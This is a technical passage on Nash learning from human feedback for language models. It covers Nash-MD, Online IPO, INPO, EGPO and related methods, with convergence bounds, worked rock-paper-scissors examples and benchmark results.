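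Averaging the parameters takes much less storage. But a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so a model with averaged parameters may not behave like the average of the models. Munos and colleagues tried this approach in Nash-EMA, where the opponent's parameters are an exponential moving average of the trained policy's past parameters. In their main proposal, they instead aim for last-iterate convergence, where the policy at the end of training approaches the target.

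### Mirror descent

Mirror descent improves a policy in steps whose length it measures by KL divergence. If response y currently has payoff g(y), a step of size η chooses the policy that maximises

η·Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π, π_t),

where π_t is the current policy. This is the reward-maximising problem again, with the current policy in place of the reference and 1/η in place of β, so the solution is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)·exp(η·g(y)).

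A small η changes the odds between responses slightly, and a large one can nearly eliminate a response in one step. In a game, g(y) is the win rate of y against an opponent who is also learning. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that if both players in a constant-sum game follow mirror descent, their average policies converge to the equilibrium. Relying on these averages brings back the storage problem.

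### The Nash-MD update

Nash-MD first moves the current policy part of the way back to the reference. It forms the geometric mixture

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

(Munos and colleagues write τ for the weight of the penalty and use β for a mixing parameter in their language-model version.) A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so it produces a response often only if both policies give that response a reasonably high probability. If one policy gives a response probability 0.9 and the other 0.0001, an equal geometric mixture gives it about 0.009 before rescaling, compared with 0.45 for an ordinary average.

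The algorithm then takes a mirror-descent step from the mixture, with the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximises η·P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π, m_t),

which works out as π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ m_t)). Only the current policy and the reference enter the update, so earlier policies can be deleted.

The step size shrinks during training. Munos and colleagues use η = 2/(β(t+2)), counting from t = 0, so the first step has size 1/β, which is 10 in the rock-paper-scissors game with reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 0.1. The exponent ηβ is then 1, so the mixture is the reference itself and the new policy is the best response to the reference, about (0.194, 0.805, 0.001). This overshoots the equilibrium, (0.387, 0.424, 0.189), and almost eliminates scissors. The next table shows further steps. Its last column shows online mirror descent, an alternative that plays against the current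 policy, with the same step sizes.

| Step | Step size | Opponent (rock, paper, scissors) | New policy | KL(π*, new policy) | Same, online mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.194, 0.805, 0.001 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 0.694, 0.279, 0.027 | 0.104, 0.894, 0.002 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.479, 0.496, 0.025 | 0.086, 0.898, 0.015 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.272, 0.612, 0.117 | 0.107, 0.709, 0.184 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
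| 10 | 1.82 | 0.475, 0.309, 0.216 | 0.430, 0.387, 0.183 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.18 | 0.409, 0.465, 0.126 | 0.331, 0.541, 0.128 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The divergence starts at 0.451 at the reference, so the first step more than doubles it. Paper stays dominant for several steps because the opponent still plays rock often. The policy passes close to the equilibrium at step 10, then drifts away a little before settling.

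### The convergence bound

Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1)).

The proof tracks the divergence from the regularised winner π* over one step. Two facts do most of the work. Because the mixture lies between the current policy and the reference,

KL(π*, m_t) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π*, π_t) + ηβ·[KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(m_t, π_ref)].

A general property of mirror descent gives

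KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, m_t) + η·[1/2 − P(π* ≻ m_t)] + 2η².

When we add the two inequalities, the win rate and the two divergences from the reference combine into the payoff of the penalised game. What remains, apart from the first and last terms, is η·[1/2 − P_β(π* ≻ m_t)]. This can't be positive, because π* guarantees a payoff of at least one half against any opponent. So

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

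At each step, the penalty reduces the divergence between the policy and the target by a fraction ηβ, and the finite step size adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size the bound never falls below 2η/β, so the steps must shrink. At the first step ηβ is 1, so the bound on the divergence is 2/β² regardless of the starting policy. Induction with the shrinking step sizes then gives the theorem.

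At β = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T+1), so it guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 only after 7,999 steps. It takes more than 1,700 steps to guarantee that the policy is closer to the target than the reference it started from. After 16 steps the bound is 47, but the actual divergence is 0.03. At β = 0.01 the bound is a hundred times larger.

Some of this slack is easy to remove. The 2η² error term comes from a lemma for general payoffs, but win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, reduces it to η²/8. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the bound becomes 1/(2β²(T+1)), which still scales with 1/β². At β = 0.1, reaching a divergence of 0.1 then takes 499 steps.

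The bound does not contain the number of possible responses or the smallest probability under the reference policy, which matters for language models because the number of possible texts is enormous. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a policy that can set the probability of each response separately, so it does not cover sampling noise or the shared parameters of a real network.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) states that Nash-MD converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The original theorem for Nash-MD proves only the slower 1/T rate, whereas the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues does have a proof of linear convergence.

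### Playing against the current policy

Online mirror descent on the penalised game maximises η·P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π, m_t). This objective differs from Nash-MD's only in the opponent, which is the current policy π_t instead of the mixture m_t.

The table shows that this difference has a large effect at first. Online mirror descent plays scissors 76 per cent of the time after the third step and rock 88 per cent of the time after the fifth. Each new policy is a response to an extreme policy, so it is extreme too. Nash-MD responds to the mixture, which is less extreme than the current policy, so its response is also less extreme.

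Munos and colleagues did not expect training against the current policy to reach the equilibrium in its last iterate, even with exact win rates. They knew of a proof that this update converges, but the proven rate depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy assigns to any response, which is tiny for text.

Later proofs are more favourable. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that, for small enough steps, this update satisfies

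KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ηβ)·KL(π*, π_t),

with no added error term. The proof covers steps up to 4β/(1+4β²), about 0.38 at β = 0.1. At that constant step size, the divergence in rock-paper-scissors must fall below 0.1 within 39 steps, far sooner than either version of the Nash-MD bound guarantees. Up to a rescaling of the step, the update is also the magnetic mirror descent of Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, who had already proved linear convergence to quantal response equilibria. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another last-iterate guarantee for mirror descent with a carefully chosen step size. Its rate improves when preferences are close to differences between scores.

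The common statement that mirror descent converges only on average is true of the game without a penalty. With the penalty and small steps, the current policy converges too. The mixture opponent, at least in this small game, allows it to converge with large steps as well.

### A preference model for text

There are too many possible texts to compute P(y ≻ m_t) for each one, so the practical version of Nash-MD estimates it from samples. To compare two responses, Munos and colleagues train a pairwise preference model. They start with a language model and give it a text, two summaries and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. They pass one of the model's output values through a sigmoid to get a number between 0 and 1, and train the model on human comparisons so that this number predicts the raters' choices.

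The experiments used 92,820 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. A preference model with three billion parameters agreed with the raters on about 78 per cent of a high-confidence test set, while a reward model of the same size reached 76 per cent. Increasing the preference model to eleven billion parameters helped little.

A preference model can represent cycles, but its preferences may contain few. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, measured this for PairRM, an existing pairwise model, on summaries generated by language models. The closest Bradley–Terry fit differed from PairRM's probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average, and 1.4 per cent of triples formed a cycle. On this task, then, using a preference model instead of a reward model changes the game little. Summaries of short posts may be an easy case for a reward model,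 since raters mostly want the same things from them.

The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the model's estimates for the two orders of a pair sum to 1, which the game requires. Averaging the model's answers over both orders would fix this but take twice the computation.

### The policy gradient

For each prompt, the training method, called Nash-MD-PG, samples a response y from the current policy and a response y' from the opponent. It then changes the parameters in the direction that makes y more likely, multiplied by

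P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

If this multiplier is negative, the step makes y less likely. Suppose the preference model gives y a 70 per cent chance of beating y', and β is 0.008. If y is e^5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the multiplier is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16, and the step makes y more likely. At a factor of e^25, the penalty reaches 0.20 and the multiplier is zero. Above that, the step makes y less likely.

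The 1/2 is a baseline. Subtracting this constant doesn't change the average gradient, but it reduces the noise, since otherwise the updates would push up the probability of every sampled response, including those that lose. One half is a natural choice because it is the win rate of any response against itself. With this fixed baseline, Nash-MD-PG doesn't need the second learned function that PPO does. It doesn't need a preference model either if human raters are available during training, since their choice of 1 or 0 can replace P(y ≻ y').

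This method is a looser version of the algorithm in the theorem. It takes a single gradient step where Nash-MD solves an optimisation problem. It also penalises divergence from the reference rather than from the mixture, although for a single step the two penalties have the same gradient up to a constant factor. Finally, it separates the mixing parameter α from the step size, so that the opponent is proportional to π^(1−α)·π_ref^α with a fixed α between 0 and 1.

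Fixing α changes what the method can converge to. If the policy settles, it must be the best response to the mixture m, so π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ m)/β). Substituting this into the definition of the mixture gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((1−α)·P(y ≻ m)/β).

This is the equilibrium equation with β/(1−α) in place of β. The opponent is therefore the regularised winner for a heavier penalty, and the trained policy is the best response to that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1 and α = 0.125, the policy would settle at about (0.340, 0.488, 0.171) instead of (0.387, 0.424, 0.189). At α = 1 it would settle at the best response to the reference. It would settle at the regularised winner only at α = 0, which is self-play, and Munos and colleagues doubted that self-play is stable. They suggest that future versions reduce α towards zero during training, which would remove the mismatch.

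### Sampling from the mixture

The opponent in Nash-MD-PG generates text one token at a time. At each position, the program averages the next-token scores of the current policy and the reference, with weights 1−α and α, and samples a token from the result. This differs from sampling whole texts from the geometric mixture.

Suppose the policy and the reference each begin a response with A or B equally often. After A, their distributions over continuations are identical. After B, there are two continuations, and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.99 while the reference gives it 0.01. With α = 1/2, token-by-token sampling starts with B half the time. The true mixture starts with B only 17 per cent of the time, because every text that begins with B is unlikely under one of the two models. Sampling correctly would require accounting for this later difference when choosing the opening.

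The related method in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) has the same problem, and the paper proposes training a separate model to sample from the mixture. Munos and colleagues used the token-by-token version and left the analysis of the difference to future work.

### The summarisation experiment

The experiment dates from 2023 and used small models by present standards. Every policy started from the same summarisation model, which was also the reference, and trained for 10,000 steps. The game-based methods used β = 0.008. PaLM 2 Large then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The table gives the share of comparisons that each setting won against a reward-trained baseline and against self-play:

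| Mixing parameter α | Against the reward-trained baseline | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Mixing parameters from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, and none of the other 13 models in the comparison beat the one trained with 0.125. The baseline won 99.0 per cent of its comparisons with the starting model, more than any other policy, but it lost to the 0.125 model. As in the colour example, a high win rate against the starting point did not predict the result of a direct comparison.

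Sampling error alone is up to 2.3 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, and the result for 0.25 is compatible with a tie against the baseline. That setting also did worse than both of its neighbours. The opponent does not easily explain this, and it may reflect chance differences between training runs.

Nash-EMA did less well, with its four variants winning between 32.0 and 51.0 per cent of comparisons with the baseline. Munos and colleagues suspect that averaged parameters are a poor substitute for averaged policies in this setting.

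"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" warns against treating its experiment as a comparison of the game with reward maximisation. The game depends on a preference model and reward maximisation on a reward model, so a fair test would have to account for the quality of both. The experiment's stated aim was to show that the approach can be implemented, and it does. The experiment doesn't show how close any policy came to the regularised winner, because nobody trained a new opponent to exploit the finished models.

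Self-play scored 0.741 against the baseline on the regularised preference used in training, which includes the penalty, but won only 48.9 per cent of the time with PaLM 2 as judge. Part of this gap may come from the penalty, since the baseline was trained with a larger β, and part may come from overfitting to the preference model.

### The cost of the opponent

Sampling from the mixture requires two models to process every token of the opponent's response. When Tiapkin and colleagues compared training methods on Google's Gemma-3-4B, they left out Nash-MD because the available implementation was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take about a thousand GPU-hours and identified sampling from geometric mixtures as the main bottleneck.

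That estimate is for one implementation, and the method is still usable at a smaller scale. Ahmed and colleagues trained Nash-MD-PG as a baseline on models of about two billion parameters or fewer, for 5,000 steps, updating only small add-on modules. Their own method avoids mixing the two models' token scores, but it has to train a second policy in place of the mixture. Setting α to zero takes even less compute, since both responses then come from the current policy through ordinary sampling.

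## Self-play training with Online IPO and INPO

Nash-MD-PG becomes self-play when its mixing parameter is zero. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced Online IPO, which makes the same average update by turning each comparison into a small regression problem.

### One training step

The current policy produces two responses to a prompt, y and y', and a rater or judge says which is better. Let p be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and let ρ(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the log-ratio of a response to the reference policy. The program then changes the policy's parameters slightly to reduce

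[ρ(y) − ρ(y') − (p − 1/2)/β]².

The target for the difference in log-ratios is therefore 1/(2β) if y wins and −1/(2β) if it loses. (Tiapkin and colleagues give the target as p/(2β), which is the same only if p is coded as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.) If a preference model gives a probability instead of a win or loss, that probability can replace p.

In rock-paper-scissors with the reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. Training starts at the reference, where every log-ratio is zero. If the policy samples paper and rock, paper wins, so the step makes paper more likely and rock less likely.

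The error is nonzero at the regularised winner, (0.387, 0.424, 0.189). There the log-ratio of paper exceeds that of rock by 2.17, which is 2.83 below the target of 5. It exceeds that of scissors by 0.81, which is 5.81 above the target of −5. The second error is about twice as large, but the policy plays rock about twice as often as scissors, so the two errors cancel on average. The errors in the comparisons for rock and for scissors also cancel, so the average update is zero.

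### Why this is a policy gradient

Differentiating the squared loss, with the two samples held fixed, gives the direction of the step for one comparison:

(2/β)·[p − 1/2 − β(ρ(y) − ρ(y'))]·[∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')].

Averaging over raters replaces p with P(y ≻ y'). Swapping y and y' changes the sign of both brackets, so the terms with ∇log π(y) and ∇log π(y') contribute equally. The average step is therefore twice the ∇log π(y) term.

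Averaging the first bracket over y' then gives P(y ≻ π) − 1/2 − β·ρ(y) + β·KL(π, π_ref). The second and last terms don't depend on y, and they drop out because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. What remains is

(4/β)·E[(P(y ≻ π) − β·ρ(y))·∇log π(y)], averaged over responses y from π.

This is 4/β times the gradient of the policy's payoff in the penalised game, with the opponent fixed at the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove the same equivalence but print the factor as 2/β. The difference only rescales the learning rate.

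Tiapkin and colleagues show that the match also holds for individual comparisons. The formula for one comparison is a standard policy-gradient estimate from two samples, in which the penalty on one response serves as a baseline for the other. Nash-MD-PG changes the probability of only one response per comparison, while Online IPO raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both responses makes the gradient less noisy.

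The squared loss is essential to this result. Online DPO also compares fresh responses from the current policy, but it uses a logistic loss. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, when there are only two possible responses, online DPO can converge to the regularised winner only if raters are evenly split between them. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward-maximising policy that offline DPO targets is also a stationary point of online DPO.

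### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

Offline IPO uses the same loss on pairs from a fixed policy μ. The best-fitting log-ratio for each response y is P(y ≻ μ)/β plus a constant, so the resulting policy is the best response to μ. In the rock-paper-scissors example with pairs from the reference, this policy loses over 80 per cent of games to an opponent who always plays scissors. The data contain few games against paper, however long training lasts, because the reference stays fixed.

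The loss also does little to constrain the policy on responses that are missing from the data. Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can produce a policy that favours such responses despite having a low loss on the data. Online training would sample these responses and have them judged.

They tested the online methods on article summaries, with a policy of 770 million parameters. A preference model of three billion parameters labelled the training pairs, and PaLM 2 judged the results. The table shows how often Online IPO won, averaged over three training runs of each method:

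| Opponent | Win rate of Online IPO |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% |
| Online DPO | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% |
| Reward-trained policy | 79.1% |

IPO-MD draws both responses from the mixture that Nash-MD-PG uses for its opponent. The two methods have the same fixed point for the same β and mixing parameter, yet IPO-MD won 60.8 per cent of its comparisons with Nash-MD-PG. The researchers tuned each method separately, so the settings may have differed, but the result suggests that how a method updates the policy can matter as much as its theoretical fixed point.

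The 79.1 per cent is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the reward-trained policy by its win rate against the starting model after 10,000 steps. They then trained the other methods for up to 30,000 steps and kept the checkpoints that did best against that policy. They conclude that Online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to the equilibrium than the other methods, but beating a few opponents doesn't show how much a best response could gain against either one.

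### Circling and overshooting

A policy that trains against itself can circle the equilibrium because its opponent changes with every step. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays slightly too much paper. Scissors then wins more often, so training makes it more likely. By the time paper has fallen back to its equilibrium share, scissors is too common, which favours rock, and so on. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the equilibrium as it circles.

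For a uniform reference, we can calculate the motion near the equilibrium exactly. Suppose the policy has one parameter per response, the logarithm of its unnormalised probability, and takes gradient steps on its payoff. With very small steps, the policy spirals inwards at every positive β. But each step also carries it slightly outwards, because the step is straight and the path curves. If the steps are larger than 6β/(β² + 1/12), the outward movement exceeds the inward movement and the policy spirals away from the equilibrium.

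| β | Distance from equilibrium remaining after one turn, with very small steps | Largest step size that still converges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.072 |

At β = 0, there is no inward pull and a step of any size moves the policy outwards.

Minimising the squared loss completely before collecting new pairs would produce a sequence of exact best responses, an extreme case of overshooting. A short calculation shows why this sequence converges when β exceeds 1/2, the threshold from Vojnović.

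For two policies, let s be the gap between the largest and smallest values of the logarithm of their probability ratio. Their total variation distance is at most s/4. Switching the opponent from one policy to the other therefore changes the difference between two responses' win rates by at most s/2. The log-probabilities of the best-response policy depend on win rates divided by β, so the same gap measured between the two best-response policies is at most s/(2β). If β is above 1/2, each best-response step shrinks the gap.

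This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, a policy that starts near the equilibrium converges under repeated best responses for any β above 0.29. But language-model experiments often use much smaller values. The Nash-MD experiment used 0.008, and the INPO runs in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* used values between about 0.0006 and 0.0025. By contrast, Calandriello and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10 for Online IPO.

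Moving the reference after each round removes the pull towards a fixed policy. If each round's best response is penalised only for leaving the previous policy, small deviations from the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors grow by 4 per cent each round at β = 1 and triple each round at β = 0.1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that, with IPO and DPO, poor choices of sampling policy and reference can make repeated training oscillate or collapse onto a few responses. It also identifies settings that avoid both problems.

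### A convergence theorem for parametrised policies

Most convergence proofs for the penalised game assume that each response's probability can be adjusted freely. Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyse gradient steps on a policy's parameters. The payoff is no longer concave in these parameters, so the proof needs another way to rule out flat regions far from the equilibrium.

The theorem depends on three constants. G limits how much the policy can change for a given change in its parameters, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The third, m, sets a minimum steepness: the squared length of the gradient must be at least 2m times the exploitability, apart from a small allowance for the limits of the network. If

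βm ≥ G²

and the gradients are exact, each step of size 1/(2L) multiplies the exploitability by at most 1 − m/(4L). It falls at this rate until it reaches a floor set by the allowance.

The condition requires a large β even in a small game. For a policy with one parameter per response, G² is 1/2. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, m can be at most β/3, the steepness near the equilibrium, so β must be at least 1.22. If the equilibrium is uniform over 100 responses, β must be at least 7.1, and at that value the penalty prevents any response's probability from rising more than about 15 per cent above its reference value.

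The condition exists because the best response changes during training. A step that improves the policy against its old opponent also creates a new opponent with a new best response, so exploitability can still rise. The proof bounds this effect by the size of the policy change times the distance between the new policy and its best response. For a given exploitability, that distance can be as large as a constant multiple of 1/√β, so the effect is harder to control when β is small.

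Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the method needs the condition or only the proof does. The small-step calculation above suggests that the method doesn't need it in rock-paper-scissors, at least near the equilibrium, and the proof of Sokota and colleagues for magnetic mirror descent has no such condition. But in experiments with small β, exploitability sometimes rose during training.

Real comparisons also make the gradients noisy, and the noise moves the best response too. The theorem deals with this by shrinking the steps in proportion to 1/t and increasing the number of comparisons per step in proportion to t. Up to logarithmic factors, the costs of reaching exploitability ε are:

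| Policy | Updates | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular: one prompt, one parameter per response | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Contextual: many prompts, shared parameters | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |

Reducing the exploitability tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many comparisons in the tabular case and 10,000 times as many in the contextual case. The contextual rate is slower because the reference may give some responses extremely low probabilities on some prompts, which can make the gradient estimates very large. If such prompts are rare enough, the rates are the same as in the tabular case.

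Both results also require β to exceed a minimum that depends on the policy. The contextual result assumes that every change of parameters affects the policy's output. Large neural networks are unlikely to satisfy this, since many different parameter settings produce nearly the same output.

### INPO: self-play in rounds

Online IPO collects new comparisons for every gradient step. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead collects a large batch, trains on it for a while and then repeats. Minimising the IPO loss alone on each batch would produce the unstable sequence of best responses, so INPO also keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

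Each round aims at one step of online mirror descent from the current policy π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)),

where m_t is the geometric mixture from Nash-MD, with weight ηβ on the reference.

(The paper writes τ for the penalty weight and uses η for the inverse of the step size.) The loss for one comparison is

[log(π(y)/m_t(y)) − log(π(y')/m_t(y')) − η(p − 1/2)]².

This is the IPO loss with the mixture in place of the reference and η in place of 1/β. When ηβ = 1, the two losses are identical, and a round produces the exact best response. A smaller η gives more weight to the current policy, so each round changes the policy less.

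The mixture appears in the loss, but training doesn't require sampling from it. Its unknown normalising constant cancels, so the probabilities that the current policy and the reference give to the two responses are enough. Both responses are sampled from the current policy. If the pairs are independent and the labels are random draws from the preference function, the policy with the lowest expected loss is exactly π_{t+1}.

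Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for exact updates with shrinking steps. After T rounds,

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T+1)),

where C is the larger of 1 and βB, and B is an assumed limit on the size of the log-ratios ρ(y). The assumption is harmless for exact updates that start at the reference, because the update formula itself then keeps every log-ratio between −1/β and 1/β, so C is 1.

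The bound is four times the one for Nash-MD and is too loose to be informative for short training runs. With β = 0.0025 and three rounds, it exceeds one million, although the divergence of π* from the reference is at most 400. The default step size in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* is 133 at this β. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, the exact update converges only for step sizes below 0.06. Three rounds of training may still improve a language model, but the improvement can't be attributed to convergence in the theorem's sense.

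### How the labels differ from the theory

The language-model experiments also depart from the assumptions about pairs and labels. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses, compared them in a knockout tournament using a preference model, and trained on the best and worst. The tournament takes 11 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 28.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai et al., 2026) points out that a judge that always labels the higher-scoring response as the winner removes the randomness that the squared loss relies on. If 70 per cent of raters prefer y to y', random labels give an average target of 0.2η for the difference between them. If the judge always picks y, the target is 0.5η, as it would be if every rater preferred y.

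With ordinary pairs, the target of training on such labels would be the regularised winner of a different game, in which every majority counts as unanimous. Kreweras's version of maximal lotteries similarly uses only the sign of each majority. Selecting the best and worst of eight responses moves the target further, because neither is a typical response of the current policy.

### Benchmark results

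Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3 for three rounds and tested it on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo and adjusts for length. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10.

| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
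|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| Self-Play Preference Optimization | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |
| INPO with β = 0 | Preference model | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |

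INPO came first on all three benchmarks, but representing cyclic preferences can't explain most of its lead. A reward model can't represent such preferences, and INPO with a reward model as judge still beat iterative DPO by 9.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Switching INPO to the preference model added another 5.0 and 3.1 points, though some of that gain may have come from the preference model being a more accurate judge.

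Removing the penalty (β = 0) changes the target from the regularised winner to a von Neumann winner, and it lowered the scores by only about one point. Three rounds may be too few for the choice of target to change the policy much.

The training mostly preserved the model's other abilities. Its average score on six academic benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.0, with large gains on mathematical word problems and truthfulness, but its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 30.2 to 28.9 per cent.

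INPO's small model outscored Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, with 42.6 against 40.5 per cent, but was far behind on Arena-Hard, with 37.8 against 60.4. Training had evidently led it to produce answers that the AlpacaEval judge preferred, so the AlpacaEval result doesn't show that it matches a much larger model.

A later method has since beaten INPO's scores in a direct comparison. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* introduces DENPO, which adds a term that keeps the policy close to its recent samples and a way of looking for opponents that the data cover poorly. Both methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with the same judge and four step sizes. Each cell gives the win rates on AlpacaEval (judged by GPT-4 Turbo) and Arena-Hard:

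| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8% / 50.8% | 44.3% / 50.7% |
| 2 × default | 44.2% / 48.6% | 45.5% / 53.1% |
| 4 × default | 39.6% / 38.7% | 47.5% / 51.4% |
| 8 × default | 26.8% / 17.7% | 47.9% / 55.1% |

INPO with the largest step did worse than the untrained model, which scored 28.6 and 36.4 per cent. This is consistent with overshooting, although β was also lower in the last two rows. DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but INPO was slightly ahead on both with the default step size. Scores varied by one or two points between training runs in most settings, so the evidence that DENPO works with large steps is stronger than the evidence that it outperforms INPO.

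### More than one opponent

INPO uses a single opponent, the current policy. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends INPO to several opponents, which can be earlier versions of the policy or other models. The update makes a response more likely if its average advantage over the opponents is higher than that of other responses.

Adding players does not change the equilibrium if all n players share one preference function, one reference policy and one β, and each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others minus the usual penalty. When every player uses the regularised winner, each is playing a best response. This is the only equilibrium, because the terms for each pair of players cancel as they do in the two-player uniqueness proof.

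When the players are identical, the extension changes the path of training but not the target. The target does change when opponents have different preferences or fixed policies. Averaging over past policies may reduce the circling, as it does in fictitious play, but it again requires storing those policies or at least their responses. The paper's convergence result is about the joint empirical distribution of play, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the last policy is close to the equilibrium.

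### Image generators

Hu and colleagues adapted INPO to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so their method, Diff.-NPO, replaces the log-probabilities with a measure of how accurately the model predicts the noise at a randomly chosen step. It also replaces the squared loss with a logistic one.

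They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. For each prompt, five automatic scorers ranked eight images, and the method trained on the images with the best and worst average ranks. The table gives average win rates against the original models:

| Model and test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Parti-Prompts | 71.1% | 72.6% |
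| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSV2 | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| SDXL, Parti-Prompts | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| SDXL, HPSV2 | 75.2% | 77.3% |

The same five scorers labelled the training images and evaluated these results, so the win rates show how well the method raises those scorers' ratings, not whether people prefer the images. The averages also hide a loss on Parti-Prompts, where the trained SDXL beat the original only 45.8 per cent of the time on CLIP, the scorer that measures how well an image matches its prompt.

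Diff.-NPO uses INPO's self-play with a logistic loss, which worked better than the squared loss in its experiments. With this loss, the method doesn't generally aim at the regularised winner. Once the policy stops changing, the previous and current policies are the same, so their terms in the loss cancel. This leaves the condition for a stationary point of online DPO, with the penalty weight multiplied by ηβ, the reference policy's share of the mixture.

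This also complicates the comparison with online DPO, which is the special case ηβ = 1. Diff.-NPO did best with ηβ = 1/2, where its Stable Diffusion 1.5 images averaged 0.89 on ImageReward, one of the scorers, compared with 0.69 for online DPO. Halving ηβ keeps each round closer to the previous policy but also halves the effective penalty for leaving the reference. To separate the two effects, one would also have to run online DPO with half the penalty.

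## EGPO and Nash Prox: making self-play stable

During self-play, the policy can circle the regularised winner, and large steps push it further away. Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO) counters this by taking a trial step and training against the policy that step reaches. Nash Prox instead adds a second KL penalty that pulls the policy towards a slowly moving copy of itself.

### A trial step

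Each EGPO update has two parts, which share a starting point. This is the geometric mixture m_t from Nash-MD, proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ηβ)·π_ref(y)^(ηβ). The trial step responds to the current policy:

π_trial(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t)).

The real step starts again from m_t but responds to the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_trial)).

The program then discards the trial policy. On its own, the trial step is online mirror descent, the update that INPO is designed to make in each round. Zhou and colleagues derived the method by simplifying an algorithm for general two-player games. The preference game is symmetric, so one policy can play both sides.

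The trial step corrects for the curve of the policy's path. At the end of a straight step, the direction of motion points slightly more towards the centre. Moving in this new direction from the original point keeps the policy from drifting outwards.

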